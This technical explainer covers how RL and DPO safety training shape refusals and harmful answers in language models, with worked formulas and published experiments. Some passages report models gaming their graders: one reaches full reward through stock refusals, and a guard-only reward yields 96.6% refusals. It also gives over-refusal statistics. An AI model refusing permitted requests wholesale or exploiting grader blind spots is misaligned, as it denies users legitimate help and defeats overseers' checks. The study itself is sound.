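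The formula predicts less harm when β is smaller, and developers do choose small values. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the main safety experiments in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) use the same value. With a reward gap of 1, D/β would be 1,000, and the formula would predict practically no harm of the kind that the grader recognises. DeepSeek also replaced its reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which further weakens the KL constraint. In runs like these, the amount of harm that remains depends little on the KL term and much more on the grader's mistakes, the answers that sampling misses and the point at which training stops.

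However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty (a small β) concentrates the model on fewer and fewer valid outputs when the grader only separates valid from invalid outputs and the network can't represent the ideal solution. On dangerous requests, a model could earn full reward from such a grader by always giving the same stock refusal.

### What sampling from the current model adds

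The formula describes an endpoint, which RL has to reach by scoring samples from the model being trained. Scoring those samples would prevent the outcome in the earlier four-class example, where training on one fixed pair raised the probability of the other harmful answers from 10% to 50%. Eight fresh samples from that model would include at least one of those answers 99.6% of the time, and a competent grader would penalise any that appeared.

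On-policy sampling can add information about absolute probability even to DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that if chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, β is 1, and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the DPO optimum is the distribution of the chosen responses. If those are all harmless, the optimum gives harmful responses zero probability. Each comparison is still relative, but responses that the reference model produces more often are also rejected more often, so the dataset as a whole reflects how probable each response is.

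A small group of samples will usually miss rare harmful answers. If harmful answers to a prompt have a total probability p, the chance that a group of eight samples contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 57% for p = 0.1, 7.7% for p = 0.01 and 0.8% for p = 0.001. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer when p = 0.001, a developer would need about 3,000 samples for the same prompt.

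Training runs fall far short of that. Lee and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 32 prompts at each of 300 steps. That makes 9,600 groups from a pool of 12,000 prompts, so each prompt came up less than once on average. About 40% of the prompts were harmful. If each of those had a harmful mass of 0.001, the run would have produced about 31 harmful responses to penalise. Any reduction on the thousands of other harmful prompts would have to come from generalisation. Angell and colleagues did find rare harm of this kind, in some cases only after drawing up to 10,000 samples per request.

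### How GRPO turns scores back into comparisons

Many recent pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm from DeepSeek. The model answers each prompt several times, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = ( score − group mean ) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. The subtraction removes the zero point, and the division removes the scale. Here are some groups of four, where 0 is clearly harmful and 1 is safe:

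| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

Four equally scored answers give no training signal, whether all are harmful or all are safe. The formula gives 0/0 here, which implementations treat as zero. In the last row, all four answers are harmful and one is slightly milder. GRPO rewards that milder answer as strongly as it rewards the only safe answer in the row above. Although the grader scores each answer separately, the update compares them, so it has the familiar weakness of reinforcing the least harmful answer even when all are harmful.

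With groups of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference in score, so each group is a plain preference pair. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove the general version for right-or-wrong scores in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, where GRPO performs preference optimisation between the group of correct answers and the group of incorrect ones. The odds calculation above is only a rough guide for GRPO, because the algorithm combines rewards with the reference model differently from the exponential formula, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows.

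Unlike training on a fixed set of pairs, reinforcement learning uses fresh samples, and with a safe-or-unsafe grader a harmful answer can be on the winning side only if the grader misjudges it. The weighting also helps with rare failures, because one harmful answer among eight gets an advantage of −2.65, while each of the seven safe ones gets +0.38.

But such a grader gives little signal when a model fails almost always or almost never. If 90% of the model's probability is on harmful answers, 43% of groups of eight sampled answers will be entirely harmful. At 99%, that rises to 92%, and at 1%, 92% of groups will be entirely safe. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a safe-or-unsafe reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical scores and so gave no training signal. Using the judge's probability as the reward lowered that share to 70–75%, because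 two safe answers, or two unsafe ones, could now get different scores. The last row of the table shows the risk of this approach.

### Likelihood displacement under GRPO

GRPO compares answers with each other, so it may also suffer from likelihood displacement, in which better answers lose probability while the training objective improves. Deng, Ren and colleagues tested for this on mathematics questions, using models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the question only if some were right and some wrong. They then applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. For many questions it barely rose, and for some it fell. Without the penalties on wrong answers, the log-probability rose much more, several times as much for many questions. But a model trained without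 any penalties had a 1.3% lower average score, so the penalties also helped. The harm came mostly from penalising wrong answers that were nearly right, because this also penalised steps they shared with correct answers.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with models that use a search engine, reports that the effect made a training run collapse. Between roughly steps 60 and 120, the reward rose while the likelihood of correct responses steadily fell. The run collapsed after step 120, when the likelihood dropped sharply and the updates became huge. By then many wrong responses began with a correct search, so penalising them also penalised the opening of correct responses. Adding a corrective term that acts only when a response's likelihood falls stabilised training and improved results by 37% to 45% relative to plain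 GRPO.

These experiments involve no harmful requests. Refusals and harmful answers usually begin differently, so they may have less in common than two attempts at the same sum do. Some harmful answers, however, open with a refusal and then comply. Lee and colleagues found many of these when they used an open safety classifier, WildGuard, as the reward. Penalising such an answer as a whole would also lower the probability of the refusal it starts with.

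In the middle phase of the search experiment, individual correct responses became less probable while the share of correct samples grew, because other correct responses replaced them. A fall in the likelihood of particular safe responses therefore need not mean more harm. In on-policy safety training with a safe-or-unsafe grader, the average score estimates one minus the probability of a harmful output, as judged by that grader, whereas a pairwise loss does not provide this estimate.

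### Pointwise safety graders in practice

DeepSeek's pointwise safety labels did not produce a very safe model. On the company's own 1,120 test questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model. An external filter, which reviews conversations after the model answers, lowered R1's rate to 8.5%. The safety reward was only a small part of the training, since preference-based rewards were used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second RL stage. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no run without the safety reward, so the reward's effect is unknown.

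The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, isolates the reward better. The team trained Qwen3-4B with a relative of GRPO and a reward of 1 if the team's guard model judged both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A second version added a helpfulness score and penalised refusals. In the mode without visible reasoning, on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, the results were:

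| Model | Safe (Qwen3-235B as judge) | Safe (WildGuard as judge) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety RL | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Guard, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

Training on the guard-only reward nearly eliminated unsafe answers, because the model learned to refuse almost everything. The third row is more useful but harder to interpret, because its remaining rate of unsafe answers is 13.5% according to one judge and 1.9% according to the other.

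Before training, the Qwen team also removed every prompt whose eight sampled answers were all safe or all unsafe. This saved computation, since those groups would have given no signal, but it also excluded the prompts on which the model failed all eight times.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the graded reward OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The training judges the model's output and no longer depends on whether the prompt deserves a refusal. One reward model scores how well a response complies with the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and gives credit for safe alternatives and well-explained refusals. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a severe violation gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is.

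Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with this method and one with refusal training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and was about as safe as the other model on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower.

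The gap between the production models was larger. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than its predecessor o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many ways besides safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores still lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. A bare refusal with safety 1 and helpfulness 0.1 scores 0.1, while a borderline violation with safety 0.5 and helpfulness 0.9 scores 0.45. The refusal would score higher only if it also offered something useful. The controlled experiment fits this pattern, since failures became milder overall but safety on malicious requests for illicit help got slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding individual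 answers, so their results don't show how either would compare with training on preference pairs.

All of these systems depend on what the grader can detect. Lee and colleagues set out to test this dependence using a commercial model called Jev as the judge. Jev returns the probability that a response is harmful, and the reward on harmful prompts was one minus that probability. With an added helpfulness reward on other prompts, training reduced the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and 3.3% in another. These figures come from greedy decoding, so they don't measure the total probability the model assigns to harmful responses.

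Before training, Jev had confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful. Under the earlier formula, harmful responses that the judge misses should survive even perfect optimisation, and become slightly more common as the harm it recognises disappears. But in the main run with the probability reward alone, responses that Jev confidently passed and a second judge called harmful fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts. This was presumably because learning to avoid the harm Jev recognised generalised to harm it had missed. With a safe-or-unsafe reward from Jev, this share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, even though attack success on HarmBench fell to about 16%, so the benchmark alone would have shown an improvement.

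Stronger judges would not have helped much. Two human annotators checked 200 responses from late in training and found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten. The annotators found these cases hard too, and never both called the same one harmful.

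## Why can both answers in a pair become less likely, or both more likely, during training?

The two answers share the model's parameters, so an update that makes a refusal more likely usually changes the probability of the harmful answer too. The DPO loss doesn't fix the absolute probabilities, so whether they rise or fall depends largely on the effects of this sharing.

### One step of DPO

Let g⁺ be the gradient of log π(y⁺ | x), a list that gives, for each parameter of the model, how fast this log-probability grows as the parameter grows. Let g⁻ be the same list for the rejected response. One training step on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

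C × ( g⁺ − g⁻ ), where C = ηβσ(−βΔ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and Δ is again the reference-relative margin. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this list of changes. (An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.) Therefore

change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C × ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

change in log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C × ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

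where ‖g‖², the squared norm, is the inner product of a gradient with itself. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, C × ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. So a small enough step never narrows the margin, but three things can happen to the separate log-probabilities. In units of C:

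| ‖g⁺‖² | ‖g⁻‖² | g⁺·g⁻ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

Developers hope for the result in the first row. In the second, both responses become less likely. In the third, both become more likely. The third case matters most for safety because training looks successful, with the loss falling and the refusal gaining probability, while the listed harmful answer also becomes more common.

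As worked out earlier, a refusal that starts at a probability of 0.30 can gain at most 1.2 in log-probability, and a 200-token refusal that starts at 0.9 per token can gain at most 21. If the refusal's log-probability keeps rising five times as fast as the harmful answer's, as in the third row, the harmful answer can become 27% more probable in the first case and nearly 70 times as probable in the second.

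Both responses can become less likely, or both more likely, only if their gradients have a positive inner product and different norms. If the inner product is zero or negative, the first row always applies, so the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls. If the norms are equal, the chosen response never falls and the rejected one never rises, however similar the responses are, because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two norms. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives bounds for each response separately, which show that the rejected response can't rise if its gradient is at least as large as the chosen one's, and the chosen response can't fall if its gradient is at least as large as the rejected one's.

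The size of a gradient depends partly on how unlikely the text is under the model. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training to raise a token's log-probability pushes its logit up by an amount proportional to one minus its current probability, so the push is 0.01 for a token at 0.99 and 0.90 for a token at 0.10. Stock refusals that are already likely should therefore have small gradients, and long, unlikely harmful answers should have large ones, which makes the second row more likely. The third row is more likely when the refusal is the unlikely text. That fits the pairs that Bilibili's team tried first, which set human-written refusals against the model's own answers.

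Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. With plain DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall, and they report that the rejected response's gradient is often larger. In another run both rose, especially towards the end. Fixes that add weight to the chosen response make it easier for that response's probability to rise, but harder for the rejected one's to fall. Two summaries resemble each other far more than a refusal resembles a harmful answer, so these runs don't show how often the third row occurs in refusal training.

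### Why the gradients overlap

Yuan and colleagues trace part of the overlap to shared words. For example, the response "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative" have identical text and context before the word that differs, so the upward and downward pushes on that text cancel. At the differing word, the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls, as intended.

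The chosen response can lose probability in the ending that both responses share. Suppose the model gives the next shared word a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.7 after "negative", because the correct answer makes the rest of the sentence more predictable. The chosen response pushes that word's logit up with a strength of 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down with a strength of 0.3. If the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the net push is −0.2, so the word becomes less likely in the chosen response too. These losses add up, and in a long ending they can outweigh the gain at the word that differs.

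To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the chosen and rejected responses were single words, the chosen one became more likely. When both labels were followed by "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and when both were followed by "sentiment based on my judgement", its probability fell further. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. Likelihood displacement under GRPO seems to have a similar cause, since it came mostly from penalising wrong answers that shared steps with correct ones.

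A refusal and a harmful answer have few words in common, so this mechanism should be weaker for them. But when a developer samples two answers to the same dangerous request from a safety-trained model, both are often refusals, and they can share most of their words.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They measure it by the fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

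Earlier papers had offered several explanations. *Smaug*, a 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues, pointed to pairs that differ by only a few edits. Others suggested that the models were too small, that many training examples interfered with each other, or that the usual round of supervised training before DPO was responsible. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment without most of these complications. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. They first trained each model to give the chosen token, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

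| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes and Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
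| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No and Never, and variants of Sure |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, but they are separate tokens. When the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, much of the lost probability therefore went to nearly identical tokens, which was harmless. But when Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell almost to zero and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

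In every catastrophic case in the table, the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings. Models that had skipped the supervised round showed similar drops, as did models trained with IPO, so the drops don't require that round or DPO's particular loss. They also don't require long responses, multiple training examples or a very small model.

#### How a preference for No can promote Yes

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers h, the hidden embedding. Each token z has a list of its own, W_z, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product W_z·h. For a pair of single tokens, the softmax total cancels and the margin is

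( W⁺ − W⁻ )·h

The margin widens fastest when h moves in the direction W⁺ − W⁻. This move also changes the logit of every other token z, in proportion to W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻).

An invented example with two numbers per token shows what can go wrong. The first number stands for denial and the second for emphasis. Let No be (1, 0), Never be (2, 1) and Yes be (−1, 0). Then W⁺ − W⁻ is (−1, −1). Never is the stronger denial, so moving away from Never and towards No is also a move towards Yes. If h starts at (1.5, −3), moving it by multiples of (−1, −1) gives:

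| | Start | Moved by 0.5 | Moved by 1 | Moved by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.786 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.269 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.175 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Yes | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.263 | 0.730 |
| Margin | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The chosen answer's probability first rises as Never becomes less likely, then falls as Yes becomes more likely. The margin grows throughout. *Stable Preference Optimization* reports a similar curve from a DPO run, in which the chosen response's probability rises slowly and then declines.

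The example keeps the unembeddings fixed. Real training also changes them, which pushes the chosen token's probability up, so displacement occurs only if the effects in the table outweigh that push. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model in which every hidden embedding can move freely, that two things push the chosen token's probability down. One is a large inner product between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. The other is the presence of likely tokens whose unembeddings point along W⁺ − W⁻, and the tokens that point most strongly in that direction also gain the most.

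#### The CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings of the two responses matter too. Razin and colleagues turned this into a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. As a model reads a response, it produces one hidden embedding per position, which it uses to predict the token there. Let S⁺ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response, and S⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Then

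CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

The first term measures how much the two sums point the same way. The second subtracts the squared length of S⁺, the chosen response's sum. If S⁺ is (2, 1) and S⁻ is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If S⁻ is instead (−1, 2), the score is 0 − 5 = −5. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

The formula resembles the gradient entanglement condition, under which the chosen response becomes less likely if g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² is positive. They are similar because, for the model's final layer of weights, both g⁺·g⁻ and ‖g⁺‖² are weighted sums of inner products between hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients in these sums were mostly positive and set them all to one to get the formula.

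They then tested the score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Ranking the pairs by edit distance, as Pal and colleagues' explanation suggests, didn't predict the falls.

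The score is harder to use for refusals because it depends on response length. In current models, the inner product of two hidden embeddings is nearly always positive (in over 99% of cases for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to S⁺·S⁻ and raises the score. A short refusal paired with a long harmful answer would tend to score high even if the two had little in common. For refusal training, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that divides by the response lengths, which also let them filter out risky pairs.

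### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) noticed that the chosen response, the rejected response and all the other responses they tracked lost probability during DPO. To explain where that probability went, they start with what happens when training makes a single token less likely.

Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of token D by a step of size s, acting directly on the logits. The logit of D falls by s × (1 − p_D), and the logit of every other token i rises by s × p_i. The tokens that are already likely thus get the largest boost. Here are the results for four tokens with s = 1, along with two other updates for comparison:

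| Token | Start | Push D down | Push A down | Push C up and D down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.610 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.174 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.213 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Pushing D down frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains ten. The rest comes from B and C, which lose probability even though they weren't penalised. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in this kind of model the penalised token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. The remaining tokens are more likely to lose probability if the distribution is very uneven or the penalised token was already improbable. If training penalises the likely token A instead of D, all the other tokens gain probability.

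If we treat the four tokens as whole answers, squeezing can make harmful answers less likely or more likely, depending on whether A is harmful. If A is a refusal and C and D are harmful, pushing D down reduces the total probability of harmful answers from 0.10 to 0.058. If a jailbreak has made A harmful, D is still harmful, and B and C are harmless, the same update raises that total from 0.71 to 0.805.

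To look for squeezing in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. At each position in a chosen response, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data during DPO, while the responses they tracked became less likely. These top tokens needn't form a sensible answer together. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect helps explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after DPO.

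They also tried to remove the suspected cause by training a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. This weakened the squeezing, and after four epochs of DPO, two judge models preferred the new model's answers to the ordinary one's in 69% and 60% of comparisons. The remedy would be awkward in refusal training because it means first teaching the model to give harmful answers. On-policy sampling should offer some of the same protection without that step, since the model is less likely to assign a low probability to a response it has just produced.

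#### Does squeezing explain likelihood displacement?

Pushing the chosen token C up and D down in the same context does not by itself make C less likely. The effects on the other tokens' logits cancel, so only the logits of C and D move. In the last column of the table, C's probability rises from 0.090 to 0.213. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token never loses probability in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the hidden embedding is fixed.

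The OLMo-1B experiment also fits poorly with squeezing alone. "No" started as the most likely token, with a probability of 0.85, so squeezing probability out of "Never" should have made "No" even more likely, but its probability fell to 0.01.

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) accepts that the effect cancels when the contexts are identical, but argues that in real responses they soon diverge. After the first word that differs, the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts and no longer cancel exactly, so squeezing can build up over a long response and across many training pairs. Ren tested this with a miniature model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. Training only on positive sequences flattened the model's predictions, while adding negative sequences of equal length concentrated them on a few tokens. Because the sequences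 were random, the test supports the idea of a build-up but gives little evidence of how large it is in real language.

This matters for refusal training because a refusal and a harmful answer often differ from the first word. After that, training lowers the probability of the harmful answer's words without directly raising the probability of alternatives in the same context. Once a model has begun to comply, the most likely alternative to a penalised word may well be another way of continuing the same harmful answer. Squeezing could then change the wording of harmful answers without making them rarer, unless training also makes the compliant opening less likely.

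### How the explanations fit together

Another explanation concerns the penalty that is supposed to keep the model near the reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) starts from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, which is a sum over all possible responses. If t is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability, the response contributes its reference probability times t log t. The value of t log t is zero at t = 1 but reaches its minimum, about −0.37, at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. In the full sum, lowering one response's probability must raise the probability of others, and the total penalty never drops below zero.

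If the penalty covers only the responses listed in the data, it can be lowered by shrinking their probabilities to 37% of their reference values, while increases elsewhere add nothing to it. Pipano and colleagues prove that this truncated objective leads to the same DPO loss as the full one. They also prove that, if some unlisted response has a reward at least as high as every listed one, each optimum of the truncated objective gives every listed response at most 37% of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet because a prompt usually has two listed responses and an enormous number of unlisted ones.

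This shows that the loss can't rule out displacement, much as Fisch and colleagues' result did. It doesn't show that training will produce displacement, since the full objective leads to the same loss and doesn't have this defect. Whether it does depends on the gradients, whose overlap and relative size determine whether a step moves the two responses' probabilities in opposite directions or the same one. The unembeddings and the softmax then help determine which other responses become more likely. The gradient-based accounts agree that every DPO step includes an upward push on the chosen response, but that other effects of the same training can outweigh it, and a margin-based loss doesn't show when this happens.

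Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly combines these explanations. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces squeezing to oversized gradients from rejected answers that the model was already very unlikely to give. DPO reduces the weight of such pairs, but often not by enough. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes between a decline in the probability of both responses, squeezing, and "valley collapse", an especially severe fall in the probability of responses that were already improbable. Recent work also supports similarity between the two answers as a cause when it is measured in the model's internal representations, since edit distance was too crude a measure.

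Some drops in the probability of chosen responses may be corrections. Kim and colleagues show that DPO raises a response's probability when the response wins comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it when the response wins less often. If a response wins 60% of its comparisons and the model implies 75%, its probability should fall somewhat.

The evidence also has limits. Yuan and colleagues, Razin and colleagues, and Ren and Sutherland all worked with models of at most 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues add that for long responses it is generally hard to say what kind of answer will become more likely. This is easier to check in refusal training, because a judge can sort the answers into refusals and compliance. When Razin and colleagues did this, they found that some of the probability that refusals lost went to harmful answers.

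## What happened when models were trained by comparison to refuse?

Results have been mixed. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with refusal as the only aim, and both then refused much less often. Other teams have since used DPO on safety data and greatly reduced the rate of harmful answers.

### The SORRY-Bench experiment

In 2024, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small model from Google, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both of which already refused most dangerous requests. They used about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. When both answers were of the same type, a general reward model chose between them, though choosing at random led to similar results.

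For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. This is hard to avoid with on-policy data from a safety-trained model, since a model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time will produce two refusals 90% of the time. Razin and colleagues kept these prompts and trained the models to prefer one refusal over the other, whereas the Apertus developers got no pairs from such prompts.

Gemma and Llama were trained with DPO for one pass through the data, about a dozen updates, with β at 0.1. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Because the answers were sampled, the share of non-refusals estimates the harmful-output rate on these prompts fairly directly, provided that the judge was right and the non-refusals were really harmful. Some clearly were, such as when Llama wrote a recruiting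 email for a pyramid scheme after training, having twice declined to in slightly different words before.

To find out which pairs were responsible, Razin and colleagues trained separate models on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had with the full dataset. The drop is easy to understand for the pairs with two non-refusals, because every chosen response complies with the request. But models trained only on refusals also complied more. This resembles the single-token experiment, in which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

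Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest one that still lowered the loss, so a lower rate might have caused a smaller drop. They don't claim the effect is universal, and they point out that DPO has often worked well.

### What the remedies changed

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added a supervised term, −λ log π(y⁺ | x), to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The second replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which various models wrote the responses and humans labelled one a refusal and the other a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, those whose two answers were least similar in the model's internal representations.

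| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the supervised term |

The last row is surprising because filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, yet the chosen responses still became much less probable. A change of −27.7 in log probability makes a response about a trillion times less likely, or about 37% less likely per token for a 60-token refusal. Since the model refused more often overall, other refusals must have become more likely. Ranking the remedies by the likelihood of the chosen responses would have put filtering below the supervised term.

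The comparison isn't fully controlled. Five per cent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32, so the filtered runs involved far less training than the full ones. The gold runs used a learning rate five times lower. Less training can't fully explain the results, because it would account for a smaller drop in refusals but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

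### Later attempts on small models

Most follow-up work has built on this result. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that filtering discards any information in near-tied pairs. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then updates the model in a direction estimated from the successful changes. A wider margin between the two responses isn't enough, because ComPO checks each probability separately. On one pair, the chosen response's log-probability under Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose slightly, from −46.761 to −46.728, and the rejected response's fell slightly, from −47.410 to −47.520.

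They also tested filtering alone, using the margin under the reference model to find and remove near-tied pairs. DPO on the remaining pairs did about as well as DPO on all of them. But the benchmarks measured the quality of everyday answers, so the result is not evidence for or against the finding about refusals.

Training by comparison can also fail without making a model less safe. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports three DPO attempts on two generations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, including the run mentioned earlier that had near-perfect training metrics. None of the three stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. The developers then used supervised training on examples of good refusals. The final version's safety score on 218 held-out requests had a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 94.1%.

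### DPO runs that did reduce harmful answers

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*. They took eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters that had no safety training, taught them to follow ordinary instructions, and then trained them on about 27,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared DPO with IPO, with SafeDPO (a variant that also uses a safe-or-unsafe label for each response) and with their own method, Suan. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

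| Training | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 39.3% | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.1% | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 4.3% | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| IPO | 29.9% | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 10.1% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked the likelihood of the chosen responses for one model, Gemma-2-9B, and found that it fell markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Over the same DPO training, the model's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench still dropped from 38.3% to 5.6%.

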